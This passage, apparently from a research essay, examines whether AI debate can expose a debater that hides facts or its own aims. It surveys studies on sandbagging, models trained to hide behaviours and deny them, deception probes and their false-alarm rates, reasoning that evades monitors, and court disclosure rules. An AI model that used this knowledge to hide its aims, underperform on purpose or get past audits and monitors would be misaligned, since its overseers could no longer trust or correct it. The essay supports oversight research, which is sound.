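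*Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024) classifies debates by whether the debaters are more capable than the judge, have more information than the judge, or are equal to the judge in both respects. None of these categories concerns a difference between the two debaters. *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (2024) extends the experiments from reading comprehension to mathematics, coding, logic and images, but again studies gaps between the judge and the debaters. *Optimizing for Persuasion Improves LLM Generalization* (2025) defines a judge's accuracy using debates between two identical copies of a debater, both of which have read the source text.

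Researchers have also begun to measure what debaters believe before a debate. A debater assigned to a false answer may believe it, and could then argue as confidently as its opponent. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs*, asked four AI models 300 questions about moral dilemmas and other matters of opinion. They asked each question five times, then reworded it, and kept the 145 questions on which every model's view stayed the same. The models then debated one another, with a weaker model as the judge.

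The debaters were more persuasive when they defended their stated beliefs. Yet when another model compared the arguments, it rated those that went against a debater's beliefs as better, especially in clarity and relevance. This suggests that a model's rating of an argument's quality is a poor indicator of whether the debater believes it.

If this persuasive advantage also holds for facts, a judge might do slightly better than chance on the coin, because Alice would argue less convincingly for tails after seeing heads. The evidence is indirect because the questions had no established right answers and the models hadn't been trained to win debates. Training that rewards winning would push a model to argue equally well for either side.

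In a later study, *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) wrote 100 pairs of true and false statements about little-known developments in science and technology. The debaters were two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, with no hidden text. Debate raised human judges' accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%, while advice from a single copy left it roughly unchanged, at 51.3% before and 48.8% after. Among AI judges, debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.9% to 90.4%, but Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, a drop that wasn't statistically significant.

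Human judges were wrong about 42% of the time even with two equally informed debaters. These debates therefore can't show how much worse judges would do if only the liar knew the decisive fact. For debates between a proposer and a critic, like those on code and logic puzzles, *When does debate help a weak judge?* recommends checking the critic's advantage over the judge before using debate on a new kind of task. The check is sensible, but a critic with a good average score could still lack the one document that decides a particular case.

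None of these experiments deliberately gave only one debater a decisive fact. The 2025 study paired different models, whose knowledge may have differed, but it didn't control those differences. Young wrote in March 2026 that no current work was studying debates between models with different knowledge.

A direct test could reuse the reading-comprehension task. The experimenters would give the decisive passage to both debaters, only the honest one, only the liar, or neither, and compare how often the judge was right. Based on the coin example, accuracy should fall towards chance when only the liar has the passage, unless the rest of the text gives the answer away. They could then let Bob cross-examine Alice or read her private reasoning, and measure how much of the lost accuracy this recovers. They could vary the debaters' tools and thinking time in the same way.

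Varying the weights is harder, because two models differ in many ways at once. Young suggests training copies of one model on medical, legal or scientific texts, so that they share general knowledge but have different specialities. Models from different companies may differ less than one would hope. Young cites a 2025 finding by Goel and colleagues that the errors of leading models become more alike as the models improve. A judge who pairs two such models may get debaters that overlook the same bug, while one of them still has a document that the other lacks.

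## Claims about a debater's own intentions and inner states

Even if Bob has read every document Alice has read, uses the same tools and runs on the same weights, he may be unable to refute her claims about herself. Three such claims matter when people supervise AI systems.

| Alice's claim | What would refute it | Who could have that evidence | Can the judge check it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| "I cannot do this task" | A run in which she does it | Alice, or anyone who gets her to do it | Yes, if the judge can recognise success |
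| "I would behave the same if unobserved" | Different behaviour in situations that differ only in whether she thinks anyone is watching | Whoever sets up the situations and keeps the records | Partly, because the judge can compare the records but can't easily confirm what she thought |
| "I am not trying to mislead you" | Proof that she chose her words for the false belief they would cause | Possibly Alice, or someone who could interpret her computation | No accepted check exists |

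When Alice says "I cannot do this task", she is making a universal claim that no attempt of hers would succeed. One success refutes it, unless she was lucky. A guess on a four-option question is right a quarter of the time, but ten right guesses in a row happen only about once in a million attempts. Failures are weaker evidence for her claim, because she controls how hard she tries.

The claim about unobserved behaviour needs more than one example, because Alice's answers vary from run to run anyway. If she cheats in 4 of 200 runs that look like tests and in 18 of 200 that look like ordinary use, chance is an unlikely explanation. If she cheats equally often in both, she may be consistent, or she may have recognised all 400 runs as tests. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black et al., 2025) cites earlier work showing that leading models can behave differently when evaluated.

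### Why one false statement doesn't prove an intention

If Alice tells the judge that an unsafe bridge is safe, she may be lying or mistaken. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, define strategic deception as systematically trying to cause a false belief in order to achieve some outcome. They compare it with simpler behaviour that also misleads people. A dog may whine at the door as if it needed the toilet and then play in the garden. Perhaps it knows what its owner will think, or perhaps it has only learned that whining opens the door. If it keeps whining when the owner is obviously sceptical, habit is the more likely explanation.

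The same doubt arises with AI systems. Smith and colleagues discuss a model that learned to summarise loan applications for another copy of itself, which then made the decision. The training data favoured certain nationalities, and a monitor penalised any mention of nationality. The model learned to describe applicants from the disfavoured countries more critically, which the monitor did not penalise. It may have planned this, but Smith and colleagues think it more likely that the model picked up a habit of writing harsher summaries. To tell whether it was a plan or a habit, researchers would have to change the model's situation in many small ways and watch how it responds.

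The rules of a debate may require Alice to defend a false answer, and Smith and colleagues think it is unclear whether a model that plays a deceptive character on instruction intends to deceive anyone. They also found that a prompt can sometimes change what a model appears to believe. So if a copy of Alice contradicts her in a different context, that doesn't show that either of them lied.

### Training on answers that people can check

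In 2020, Paul Christiano distinguished between accessible and inaccessible information in AI systems. Information is accessible if people can check it directly, or if a model trained on things they can check would also report it correctly. A person's next words are accessible because you can wait and hear them, but their thoughts may not be. A model might represent those thoughts in detail to predict the person's words, without ever learning to describe them.

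People could train the model to describe its inner states, but they could reward descriptions only for sounding plausible and fitting together. A model can earn that reward by reporting what it has worked out, or by predicting which answer its trainers would like best. Once it understands its trainers well, the second method should earn at least as much reward. It may also be simpler to learn, since the model can already predict people's reactions. On the other hand, Christiano pointed out that working out the truth and then deciding what to say takes more computation than just reporting the truth. He doubted that debate could bring out all such information on its own.

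*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) illustrates the problem with an imaginary vault. An AI system operates the vault's defences to protect a diamond, and it chooses actions by predicting what a camera will show. Some actions might let a thief take the diamond and tamper with the camera so that the diamond still appears to be there. To predict that picture correctly, the system must somehow represent the tampering. The developers therefore add a reporter, a part of the network that answers questions such as "Is the diamond still there?", and train it on easy cases where people know the answer.

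For each case x, let D(x) be the answer that follows from what the system represents, and S(x) the answer a person would give after seeing the video and the actions. The developers want a reporter that gives D(x), which Christiano and colleagues call a direct translator, but they might get a human simulator, which gives S(x). On every easy case, D(x) = S(x), so both reporters have the same training error, however the developers measure it. The answers differ only when the tampering is too subtle for a person to notice, which is when people need the reporter. If people mislabel any training case because the video fooled them, the human simulator fits the labels better.

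One proposed fix is to reward reporters whose answers change when the system's internal state changes, since a human simulator doesn't need that state. The Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* gives a counterexample. The reporter could use the internal state only as a source of random numbers for choosing among the stories that fit the video.

Christiano and colleagues were looking for worst cases, so their argument shows that honest reports may fail to appear, but not how often this would happen. In 2021, they thought even some of the simplest approaches deserved more testing. The question they chose, whether a diamond is missing, is also relatively easy because people understand what it means. A question about Alice's aims has the same training problem, and people also haven't agreed on which facts about her computation would make the answer "yes".

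Adding an opponent doesn't solve this. Suppose Alice denies any hidden aim and Bob accuses her of lying. If the judge can't tell true accusations from false ones, Bob is as likely to win by accusing an honest Alice as a dishonest one. Training will then teach him to make the accusation whenever it tends to work, and the judge learns nothing from hearing it.

### Whether an identical opponent can testify

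The best argument for Bob as a witness is that he shares Alice's weights. If training gave her a hidden aim, it gave him the same one, so he might recognise it in himself. *Can LLMs Introspect?* (Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel, 2026) describes two findings that offer some support. Plunkett and colleagues trained models to make decisions in which each feature counted by a randomly chosen amount, and the models could then report those amounts accurately. Binder and colleagues found that a model trained to predict its own behaviour did so better than a second model trained to predict the first model's behaviour from the same information.

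These abilities come from training, so a copy with the same weights should have them too. But Alice's aim may come from her prompt, her assigned side or something she worked out in private, and Bob can't find any of those by examining himself. If the aim comes from the weights, Bob has it too and may have the same reason to hide it.

*Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI* (2025) describes an experiment that puts a copy in roughly Bob's position. A model wrote a sentence and judged whether its own temperature was high or low. Temperature is a setting that controls how random a model's word choice is. The researchers then gave the prompt and the sentence to a separate run of the same model, and to other models, and asked them to make the same judgment. If the writer has privileged access, meaning a way of knowing its own state that outsiders lack, it should judge more accurately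 than the others.

According to *In-Context Neurofeedback* (2026), a model that has just written a "crazy" sentence on request generally reports a high temperature, whatever the real setting. So it seems to judge from the text, as any reader could. Similarly, *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) reports that models' judgments of whether sentences were grammatical matched their own internal probabilities no better than they matched those of other models. The overview describes the evidence for models' privileged access to their own states as mixed.

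Bob may therefore have some insight into habits that training gave them both, but he probably can't tell what Alice is doing in this particular debate any better than another reader of her words could.

### Experiments on introspection

If Alice could reliably observe her own inner states, a judge could at least learn something by asking her. Lindsey (2026), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, tested for this ability in a Claude model by changing its inner states himself. He recorded the activations that a word such as "dust" produces in the model and subtracted the average for other words to get a pattern representing that concept. He then told the model that he might inject a thought, added the pattern to its activations in some trials, and asked what it noticed.

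A trial counted as a success only if the model reported an injection and identified the concept before mentioning the word itself. Claude Opus 4.1 succeeded about 20% of the time at the best setting. The ordinary production models made no false reports in 100 trials without an injection, but some variants trained to avoid refusals made many. Lindsey calls the ability "highly unreliable".

A denial is therefore weak evidence, like a failed search that was unlikely to find a bug. If half of all trials contained an injection, a report of nothing unusual would lower the probability of one from 50% to only about 44%. A report of something unusual would be much stronger evidence.

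In another experiment, Lindsey put an out-of-place word, "bread", into the model's answer and asked about it afterwards. The model usually said the word was an accident. When he also injected the concept of bread into the activations from before that word, the model accepted the word as its own choice. Its report therefore depended on its earlier inner state, as a real memory of an intention would. But the experiment also shows that a model can sincerely claim an intention it never had.

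Singh and colleagues doubt that the models in these experiments detect injections specifically. They added trials in which the activations were unchanged but the prompt told the model that it was obsessed with some concept. When two open models, Llama-3.1-70B and Qwen-3-32B, could answer only "injection" or "nothing", they reproduced Lindsey's pattern but also labelled many of the new trials as injections. Given a third option for interference through the prompt, they couldn't reliably distinguish the two kinds of interference. The models may only notice that something is odd. Lindsey's models might do better, but Singh and colleagues couldn't test them because they had no access.

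### Audits of models with hidden behaviour

An auditor can look for signs of Alice's aims in her behaviour without settling what she knows about herself. Samuel Marks and colleagues ran a blinded audit of this kind in 2025. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) provides 56 models for auditors to practise on, each trained to have one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering users, opposing AI regulation or secretly favouring a particular country. The models often admitted the behaviour when asked directly, so the researchers trained them not to. If Alice and Bob were copies of such a model, both would deny the behaviour, so the judge would gain nothing from Bob having the same weights as Alice.

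The auditor was another AI model, Claude Haiku 4.5. It questioned each model at length and then made ten guesses about the hidden behaviour. An audit succeeded if any of the ten was right.

| Auditor's tools | Successful audits |
|---|---|
| Ordinary conversation | 35.5% |
| Conversation, plus a helper that writes varied openings for the model to continue as plain text | 58.0% |
| Conversation, plus a change to the activations meant to make the model more honest | 22.3% |

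Audit success depended greatly on how researchers had created the model. With the plain-text tool, 86.6% of audits succeeded on models that had learned their behaviour from documents describing it and then received the weaker form of training against confessions. On models that had learned their behaviour from example conversations, the gains were modest and largely disappeared after the stronger form of training against confessions. Tools that examine a model's activations helped with some of the easier models but did worse overall than the best tools that don't examine them. Sheshadri and colleagues also found that an auditor could fail to make good use of the evidence a tool turned up.

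A successful audit can give Bob evidence to show the judge. If he guesses that Alice secretly favours one country, he can look for a question where she does so and let the judge ask it. But one good guess in ten isn't enough to refute her. All 56 models had a hidden behaviour, so the success rates don't measure how often an auditor would wrongly accuse a model without one.

### Tests for deliberate underperformance

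Sandbagging means concealing an ability during a test. Taylor and colleagues studied it in a game between two teams of researchers. The red team prepared five models. Two did badly on certain tests unless the prompt contained a secret password, which let the red team prove that the ability was still there. The other three were harmless, but the red team gave some of them odd habits, such as using double negatives, to make them look suspicious.

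The blue team had to say which of five models were sandbagging. After 160 person-hours of reading transcripts, trying different prompts and examining activations, it classified only one correctly. It labelled all three harmless models as sandbagging and missed one of the two that were. The red team had trained the sandbagging models to imitate a weaker model's answers, so their failures looked genuine. With another 80 person-hours and permission to train the models, the blue team classified two of the five correctly, fewer than the 2.5 expected from random guessing.

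After training on a single correct demonstration of a test question, both sandbagging models performed at their full level. This refutes the claim that nothing would enable them to do the task, but it doesn't prove that they had been hiding the ability, because the same training sometimes improved harmless models too.

A judge who wants to know whether a model is dangerous can therefore train it and then measure what it can do, without deciding whether it was honest before the training. Taylor and colleagues recommend this for now, but caution that models with a password may be easier to bring up to full performance than models that hold back for reasons of their own. They tested only ten models, including five from a practice game, so they couldn't estimate how often each method would succeed.

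### Deception probes

A probe is a simple classifier that researchers train to recognise something in a network's activations. Smith and colleagues mention giving debaters tools that detect deception. Bob could then show the judge a reading of Alice's activations instead of making an unsupported accusation.

Researchers often score probes by their AUROC, the probability that the probe ranks a random deceptive example above a random honest one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect probe gives 1. In *AgentDecept* (2026), a probe for falsified statements reached 0.979, but it caught only 56.8% of the cases when its false-alarm rate was set at 2%, and 18.9% at 1%.

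Suppose a judge had a probe that flagged 57% of lies and 2% of honest statements, and that one statement in a hundred was a lie. Among 10,000 statements, the probe would flag 57 lies and 198 honest statements, so fewer than a quarter of the flagged statements would be lies.

The deceptive agents in that test were Gemini models, but the probe used the activations of another model, GLM-4.7-Flash, while that model processed their transcripts. The probe therefore detected something that a reader could find in the text, which isn't direct evidence of what Gemini intended.

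A probe's score can also measure something other than what it appears to. In *The Truth Was Never Gone*, Jayabahu (2026) told models a secret digit, 0 or 1, in a game where they had to give the true digit to an ally and the other one to a rival. He trained a probe to find the true digit using only conversations with allies, where the true digit is always the answer the game calls for. The probe might have learned to find either one, because its training data doesn't distinguish them, just as training can't distinguish a direct translator from a human simulator.

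In conversations with rivals, the required answer is the opposite of the true digit, so a probe with an AUROC of a for the true digit has an AUROC of exactly 1 − a for the required answer. On a model trained to lie to rivals, the probe scored 0.006 for the true digit. This low score doesn't show that the model had erased the digit, because a probe trained on both kinds of conversation recovered it from the same activations with an AUROC of 1.000. However, the second probe had more training examples, and it may only have found a leftover copy of the digit in the prompt.

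To train the better probe, Jayabahu needed lies for which he knew the truth. A judge who wants to know whether Alice is lying about her aims has no confirmed examples of such lies from her. Training on other kinds of lies may not be enough. In *One Probe Won't Catch Them All*, Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026) found that a single probe for all deception improved the AUROC by only 0.032 over their baseline, while choosing the best probe for each type of deception after seeing the results improved it by 0.108. They recommend that organisations decide which kind of deception worries them and build a probe for it.

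Smith and colleagues think a shortage of reliable examples is the main obstacle to progress on detecting deception. Researchers can confidently label a statement false, but to label it strategic they need to know the model's beliefs and goals, which is what they wanted the detector to find out.

### Thoughts that a model is ready to put into words

*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, published in July 2026 by Wes Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic, describes a way to find the concepts a model is ready to express at a given moment, whether or not it goes on to mention them. The paper calls these concepts together the J-space. Anthropic reports that once "France" is active there, Claude can use it to recall the country's capital, currency or continent. When the researchers prevented Claude from using its J-space, it could still hold a normal conversation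 but lost its more complex reasoning abilities.

This could help Bob if misleading the judge requires Alice to plan. If "the judge won't notice" appeared in her J-space just before a false statement, he would have evidence that she was misleading the judge deliberately and not just out of habit. But the concept of deception might also appear because the debate is about deception, or because Alice is considering whether Bob is lying. And since the J-space plays no part in most of what a model does, a habit of misleading people might never show up in it.

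The name "global workspace" comes from a theory of human consciousness, and *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?* (Dehaene and Naccache, 2026) discusses the comparison. Whether or not the workspace is conscious, the judge needs to know how often suspicious concepts appear in honest and dishonest debaters. Nobody has yet measured those rates for debates.

### Written reasoning

Many models write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer. This reasoning is the easiest of these sources for a judge to use because it is already in words. If Alice writes "the judge will never check this figure, so I'll make it up", Bob can quote it.

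Innocent-looking reasoning is much weaker evidence. *Agentic Large Language Models* describes experiments in which researchers planted hints about the answer in a prompt, and the models used the hints but usually didn't mention them in their written reasoning. A model can also follow a habit that never appears in its reasoning. If people reward Alice for reasoning that looks honest, training may change the wording of that reasoning without changing Alice's aim.

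The written reasoning of one leading model, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, became less informative in September 2026. The Stack quotes the model card as reporting a "substantial decrease" in monitorability compared with earlier models. *Astra is hard to monitor* quotes the card's definition of this as a decrease in how much incriminating information the reasoning contains when the model misbehaves. OpenAI tested the model both under normal conditions and after encouraging it to evade monitoring.

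OpenAI, testing its own model, concluded that models of this class could evade its monitors in the adversarial tests. It found no sign of reasoning hidden in ordinary, unrelated text, and suggested that the risk might be largely limited to tasks that need less reasoning. It also reported that Astra was less likely overall than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, to break safety and security restrictions. A model can therefore behave better on average while leaving less evidence when it misbehaves.

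Future designs may leave even less written reasoning to read. Fortune (2026) reports that Astra uses looped Transformers, which pass information through the same layers repeatedly and so can do more of their computation without producing text. Several safety experts told Fortune they were worried less about Astra itself than about other companies extending the technique until models' reasoning became completely opaque.

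### Claims the judge can check instead

A judge can sometimes avoid questions about Alice's mind by asking her to defend a claim about her conduct. Instead of "I am not trying to mislead you", she could claim that every figure she gave is correct and that she has shown the judge every document in the project folder. If Bob has access to the folder, he can refute this by finding one wrong figure or one document she left out. The claim is then false whether Alice lied or made a mistake.

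The new claim covers less than the old one. Alice could give only correct figures and complete documents and still arrange them to leave a false impression. The judge also has to think of the right things to ask for, which is hard when the judge is worried about a hidden aim that nobody has described.

To support a claim about how she behaves when unobserved, Alice could say that she never broke a certain rule in 10,000 logged jobs. Bob can search the log, and one violation refutes her. If there is none, the judge learns only that her rate of violations is probably below about 3 in 10,000 in jobs like the logged ones. A model that would break the rule only when it was sure nobody was keeping a log would have the same clean record.

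## Legal disclosure duties and adverse inference as remedies

Courts often decide cases in which one side holds the evidence that would settle the dispute. They can order that side to hand over the evidence, penalise it for hiding or destroying evidence, assume that missing evidence would have hurt its case, or give it the burden of proof. An AI debate could use versions of all these rules. They help when the lying debater knows a fact that would refute its claim, such as the contents of an email about a cracked beam, but not when nobody has the refutation, as with a bug that neither debater has found.

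### Orders to hand over evidence

In US federal civil cases, Rule 26 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure governs discovery, the pretrial stage in which each side obtains evidence from the other. Each party must first identify the witnesses and documents it may use to support its own case. It doesn't have to volunteer documents that hurt its case, but the other side can demand anything that is relevant, proportionate to the needs of the case and not privileged (confidential legal advice, for example, is privileged). Whoever signs these disclosures certifies that they are complete and correct as far as the signer knows after a reasonable inquiry, so a party can't meet the duty by refusing to look.

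The other side still has to request the documents. Someone suing a builder can demand all letters and emails about the beams without knowing that one email mentions a crack, but if they ask only for documents about the roof, they won't get that email.

Prosecutors have a stronger duty. John Brady admitted taking part in a robbery that ended in murder but said his companion had done the killing. The prosecution had a statement in which the companion admitted the killing, but didn't give the statement to Brady's lawyer. In *Brady v. Maryland* (1963), the US Supreme Court held that withholding favourable evidence violates due process if the evidence is material to guilt or punishment, whether or not the prosecutor acted in good faith. Later decisions extended the duty to evidence that only the police have, and defined evidence as material if there is a reasonable probability that disclosing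 it would have changed the result.

The usual remedy for a Brady violation is a new trial or a new sentencing hearing, but only if somebody discovers the violation. The prosecutor decides which evidence would help the defence, and the defence may never learn that withheld evidence existed.

### The missing jewel and the deleted messages

In *Armory v. Delamirie* (1722), a chimney sweep's boy found a jewel and took it to a goldsmith's shop to learn its value. The apprentice removed the stones while pretending to weigh it and gave back only the empty socket. The boy sued, but he couldn't prove what the stones were worth. The judge told the jury to value the jewel as the best that would fit the socket, unless the goldsmith produced it and showed that it was not of the finest quality.

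This is an adverse inference, in which the court assumes that the missing evidence would have hurt the side that withheld it. It was fair to the goldsmith because the court had already established that his shop took the stones. He could have avoided the highest valuation by producing them, and the jury could not suppose them to be larger than the socket would hold.

Evidence can also disappear by accident. US appeals courts used to disagree about whether a negligent loss could justify an adverse inference (*Rule 37(e)*, Judicature, 2015). In December 2015, Rule 37(e) settled this for electronic evidence, but not for physical objects. The rule applies when a party should have preserved information for a lawsuit, lost it by failing to take reasonable steps, and cannot restore or replace it, according to a federal court in *MB Realty Group, Inc. et al v. Gaston County Board of Education* (Justia).

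If the loss of information harms the other side, the court can order measures no greater than necessary to repair the harm. It can impose the severe penalties only if it finds that the party that lost the information intended to deprive the other side of it. Exterro's *FRCP & E-Discovery* lists these penalties: the judge can presume that the information was unfavourable to that party, tell the jury that it may or must presume so, or end the case with a ruling against that party.

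The committee that wrote the rule reasoned that people who destroy evidence on purpose do so because it would hurt their case, while information lost through carelessness could have favoured either side. Logikcull quotes the committee's note, in which the committee rejects an earlier decision that had allowed an adverse inference for negligence.

Courts can infer intent from circumstances. National Law Review's *Rule 37 in Action* (2025) discusses *Jones v. Riot Hospitality Group*, in which the defendants compared the plaintiff's text messages over several years. She seemed to have suddenly stopped writing to people she had been messaging almost every day. Witnesses confirmed that they had exchanged messages with her during those gaps, and the court dismissed her case.

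### Making the better-informed side prove its case

A court can also decide in advance which side loses if neither proves its case. English courts, for example, have long required someone accused of acting without a licence to produce the licence. Anyone who has one can easily do this, while the prosecution might have to search every office that issues them. The same reasoning supported asking Alice for the factors of a number she had built herself.

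The European Union now combines several of these rules in Directive 2024/2853 on defective products, which covers software. Under Article 9, someone claiming compensation must first present enough evidence to make the claim plausible. The court can then order the defendant to disclose relevant evidence it has, but only as far as is necessary and proportionate, and can protect trade secrets. The court can also require the defendant to present the evidence in a form that is easy to understand.

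Article 10 leaves the burden of proof on the claimant but adds presumptions. If the defendant fails to disclose relevant evidence as required, the court presumes that the product is defective. Unlike Rule 37(e), this presumption requires no finding of intent. The court must also presume a defect, or that the defect caused the damage, if the claimant shows that this is likely but would be excessively difficult to prove even after disclosure, for example because of technical complexity. The defendant can rebut any of these presumptions. *The Revised EU Product Liability Directive*, a Jones Day commentary on Mondaq, warns that they might significantly reduce the claimant's burden in practice.

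Member states had until 9 December 2026 to put the directive into national law, and many were late. Eversheds Sutherland's *Same Rules; Different Routes* (2026) counted only Hungary and Croatia as finished in early November, while 13 countries had reported no significant progress. That count omits Germany, which published its law on 27 October, according to A&O Shearman's *New Product Liability Act Promulgated* (2026). *Neues Produkthaftungsrecht* (Nicolas, 1 December 2026) confirmed that the German rules would apply from 9 December and cover apps, software and AI systems. The 1985 directive still governs products that reached the market before that date, so court decisions will take time to show how the new presumptions work.

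The German law also lets courts order disclosure from third parties, such as suppliers and regulators. If a third party refuses, the court doesn't presume a defect, because the defendant may have had no control over the refusal.

### Why silence can reveal everything

Economists have worked out when a sceptical audience can force people to disclose what they know. Suppose a seller knows the quality of a product, which is equally likely to be any number from 0 to 100. The seller can prove the quality at no cost or stay silent, but can't fake the proof. Buyers pay a price equal to the average quality they expect.

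If every seller stayed silent, buyers would pay 50. Any seller with quality above 50 would do better by proving it. Buyers would then know that silent sellers have qualities between 0 and 50, and would pay them only 25. Sellers between 25 and 50 would then disclose too, and buyers would pay the remaining silent sellers 12.5. This continues until buyers treat silence as a sign of the lowest possible quality. Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom each published versions of this unravelling argument in 1981.

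The argument applies to the debate about the coin. If the judge knows that Alice saw the coin and could show it, the judge can reject "it landed tails" when she doesn't show tails, even if Bob knows nothing. Someone who says an object exists has a duty to exhibit it, and this extends that duty to facts.

Milgrom and John Roberts (1986) also considered a decision-maker who isn't sceptical enough to draw this conclusion. Competition can help if people with opposed interests hold the evidence, because whenever the decision-maker is about to choose wrongly, one of them would gain from revealing the truth. This is very close to the argument for debate, but it works only if the person who would gain has the evidence. Bob hasn't seen the coin, so he can't reveal the truth to a judge who isn't sceptical enough.

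### When silence may be honest

Unravelling depends on everyone knowing that the seller has proof. Ronald Dye (1985) studied what happens when the seller might not have any.

Suppose half of sellers have proof and half know no more than the buyers. Let s be the price that buyers pay a silent seller. A seller who can prove a quality above s does so, and one whose quality is below s stays silent. Among 100 sellers, 50 have no proof, and their average quality is 50. Of the 50 who have proof, s/2 have a quality below s, and the average quality of this group is s/2. The average for all silent sellers is therefore

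s = (50 × 50 + (s/2) × (s/2)) / (50 + s/2).

This simplifies to s² + 200s − 10,000 = 0, which gives s = 100(√2 − 1), or about 41.4. Sellers whose proof shows a quality below 41.4 stay silent because buyers can't distinguish them from sellers without proof.

The result changes with the chance that a seller has proof.

| Chance that a seller has proof | Price of a silent seller's product | Silent sellers who really have no proof | Average loss to a seller without proof |
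|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 41.4 | 71% | 8.6 |
| 90% | 24.0 | 32% | 26.0 |
| 99% | 9.1 | 10% | 40.9 |

The last column compares the price with 50, the average quality of products whose sellers have no proof. As proof becomes more common, a smaller share of sellers with proof gain by hiding a bad result, but the few sellers without it lose much more. The buyers already make the best estimate they can in every row, so more careful reasoning wouldn't prevent this loss.

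### Disclosure rules for a debate

The legal rules translate into debate as follows.

| Rule | What it needs |
|---|---|
| Bob can inspect Alice's logs, context, tools and activations | Complete records that Alice can't alter, and enough time for Bob to search them |
| Alice must reveal facts that hurt her case | A way to check what she knew and whether it was relevant |
| Alice loses if somebody proves that she hid a fact | Proof that she had the fact, and a penalty that outweighs the gain from hiding it |
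| The judge counts "I don't know" against Alice | A good estimate of how often a debater in her position would know |
| Alice must prove her claim | A proof that an honest debater can supply |

Access is the simplest of these to arrange. If the email about the beam is in Alice's prompt, Bob can read it there and show it to the judge. If she searched a database, Bob can find the result in her tool log and repeat the search. But he may not have time to read a long log, and activations are even harder to interpret. A court can order a company to present evidence in an understandable form, but nobody can yet turn all of a network's activations into evidence that a judge could understand.

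Full access could also hurt an honest Alice. If she considers an objection in private and correctly rejects it, a lying Bob could quote the objection without her reason for rejecting it. US courts partly protect the notes lawyers make while preparing a case. The judge in a debate could let Alice show the rest of any passage Bob quotes, but she might still learn in training to stop writing down her doubts.

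A duty to reveal unfavourable facts applies even if Bob doesn't find them, but Alice has to decide which facts matter. She could comply by listing 10,000 documents and leave Bob to find the email among them. The judge could limit her to the five most damaging facts she knows, though a sixth might then stay hidden.

Experimenters can enforce this duty during training because they control what Alice sees. They could add the email about the crack to her prompt in half of the debates and check whether she reveals it. They would know whether she had the fact, so they wouldn't need to work out what she knew or intended. This works less well for facts she learned from her original training data, or if she learns to recognise planted documents.

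The penalty has to make concealing evidence score worse on average than revealing it. Suppose a debater gains 1 point for a win and loses 1 for a loss. When Alice has a damaging document, she wins 30% of debates if she reveals it and 70% if she hides it, so hiding it raises her average score from −0.4 to 0.4. If getting caught counts as an ordinary loss, experimenters have to catch more than 57% of concealments for honesty to score higher. If Alice loses 10 points when caught, catching 8% is enough.

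A larger penalty also does more harm to debaters who are falsely accused. If the experimenters wrongly accuse 2% of the debaters who had no such document, the 10-point penalty lowers the average score of that whole group by about 0.2 points. If Bob gains the 10 points that Alice loses, he has a strong reason to accuse her falsely, but if he doesn't, the game is no longer zero-sum, and theorems that assume a zero-sum game may not apply.

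### Punishing a debater who doesn't know

An adverse inference can make a debater lose for telling the truth. Suppose one beam in ten is cracked, and Alice argues that a particular beam is sound. She has an accurate inspection report in 95% of cases, whether the beam is sound or cracked. If she is dishonest, she shows the report when it helps her and says "I have no report" when it doesn't.

In 145 of 1,000 debates, she will say that she has no report. The beam is cracked in 100 of these, so a judge who rules against her is right 69% of the time. But in 50 of the 145 debates she really has no report, and in 45 of those the beam is sound. In those 45 debates, an honest debater would lose despite being right about the beam and telling the truth about the report.

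If she has a report only half the time, the same answer is much weaker evidence. In 550 debates she will say she has no report, and the beam will be cracked in 18% of those debates. A judge should then become more suspicious of the beam but shouldn't reject her claim on this evidence alone.

So the judge needs to know how often Alice would have a report. Experimenters could estimate this by giving fresh copies of her the same documents and tools and asking them to look for a report, without telling them which answer would help either side. If 95 of 100 copies find one, her "I have no report" is suspicious. This method can't estimate how often she would know a key she generated at random, because the copies never had it. The judge needs a similar estimate when a copy answers a planted problem with "I don't know".

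Training debaters not to say "I don't know" also has side effects. If that answer always loses, an honest debater does better by guessing and may learn to state guesses as facts. But a judge who completely excuses ignorance gives a dishonest debater a reason not to open a report that might hurt its case.

A better approach is to ask Alice what she did to find out. If she says "I searched the project folder for every file that mentions the beam and found no report", Bob can use the tool log to refute her statement if it is false. This resembles the reasonable inquiry that Rule 26 requires. The European directive applies a similar test to manufacturers. They can escape liability by proving that the defect was not discoverable given the state of scientific and technical knowledge at the relevant time, so they can't rely on their own failure to look.

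If Alice can't support her claim that the beam is sound, the judge can also disregard that claim and decide the debate on the rest of the evidence, which is a milder response than declaring that she loses. This would follow the part of Rule 37(e) that lets courts repair harm without assuming bad intent. But if the whole debate is about the beam, there may be nothing left to decide it with. The judge could then declare the question unsettled, if the rules allow a debate to end without a winner.

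### What courts have that debates lack

Allman (2024) describes the intent condition in Rule 37(e) as requiring specific intent. Using this condition in a debate would require establishing what Alice was trying to do, and there is no accepted way to check that. It would be safer to base penalties on what she had and what she disclosed, as the European presumption does.

Suppose an AI agent replaces its old messages with a summary to make room for new ones, and the summary leaves out the email about the crack. The agent may have dropped it deliberately or summarised badly. Experimenters can avoid having to decide which by saving a copy of every message somewhere the agent doesn't control. Bob can then read the original email, just as a court needs no adverse inference if a party can restore a lost file.

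Courts can also threaten witnesses with prison for lying under oath. A company that hides a document risks fines and damage to its reputation in later cases, and its lawyers risk their licences. These lasting interests make people disclose things even when they could probably get away with hiding them. An AI debater can't go to prison, has no money to lose, and may exist only until the debate ends.

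Training can partly replace such threats. A penalty makes concealment less likely in later versions of the model, even if no copy fears punishment. But training can discourage only the kinds of concealment that somebody catches, and the penalties stop when training ends. A model with an aim outside the debate might reveal everything during training and hide facts afterwards. The company that built the model has lasting interests, so the law could require it to keep the logs and could hold it liable if they are missing.

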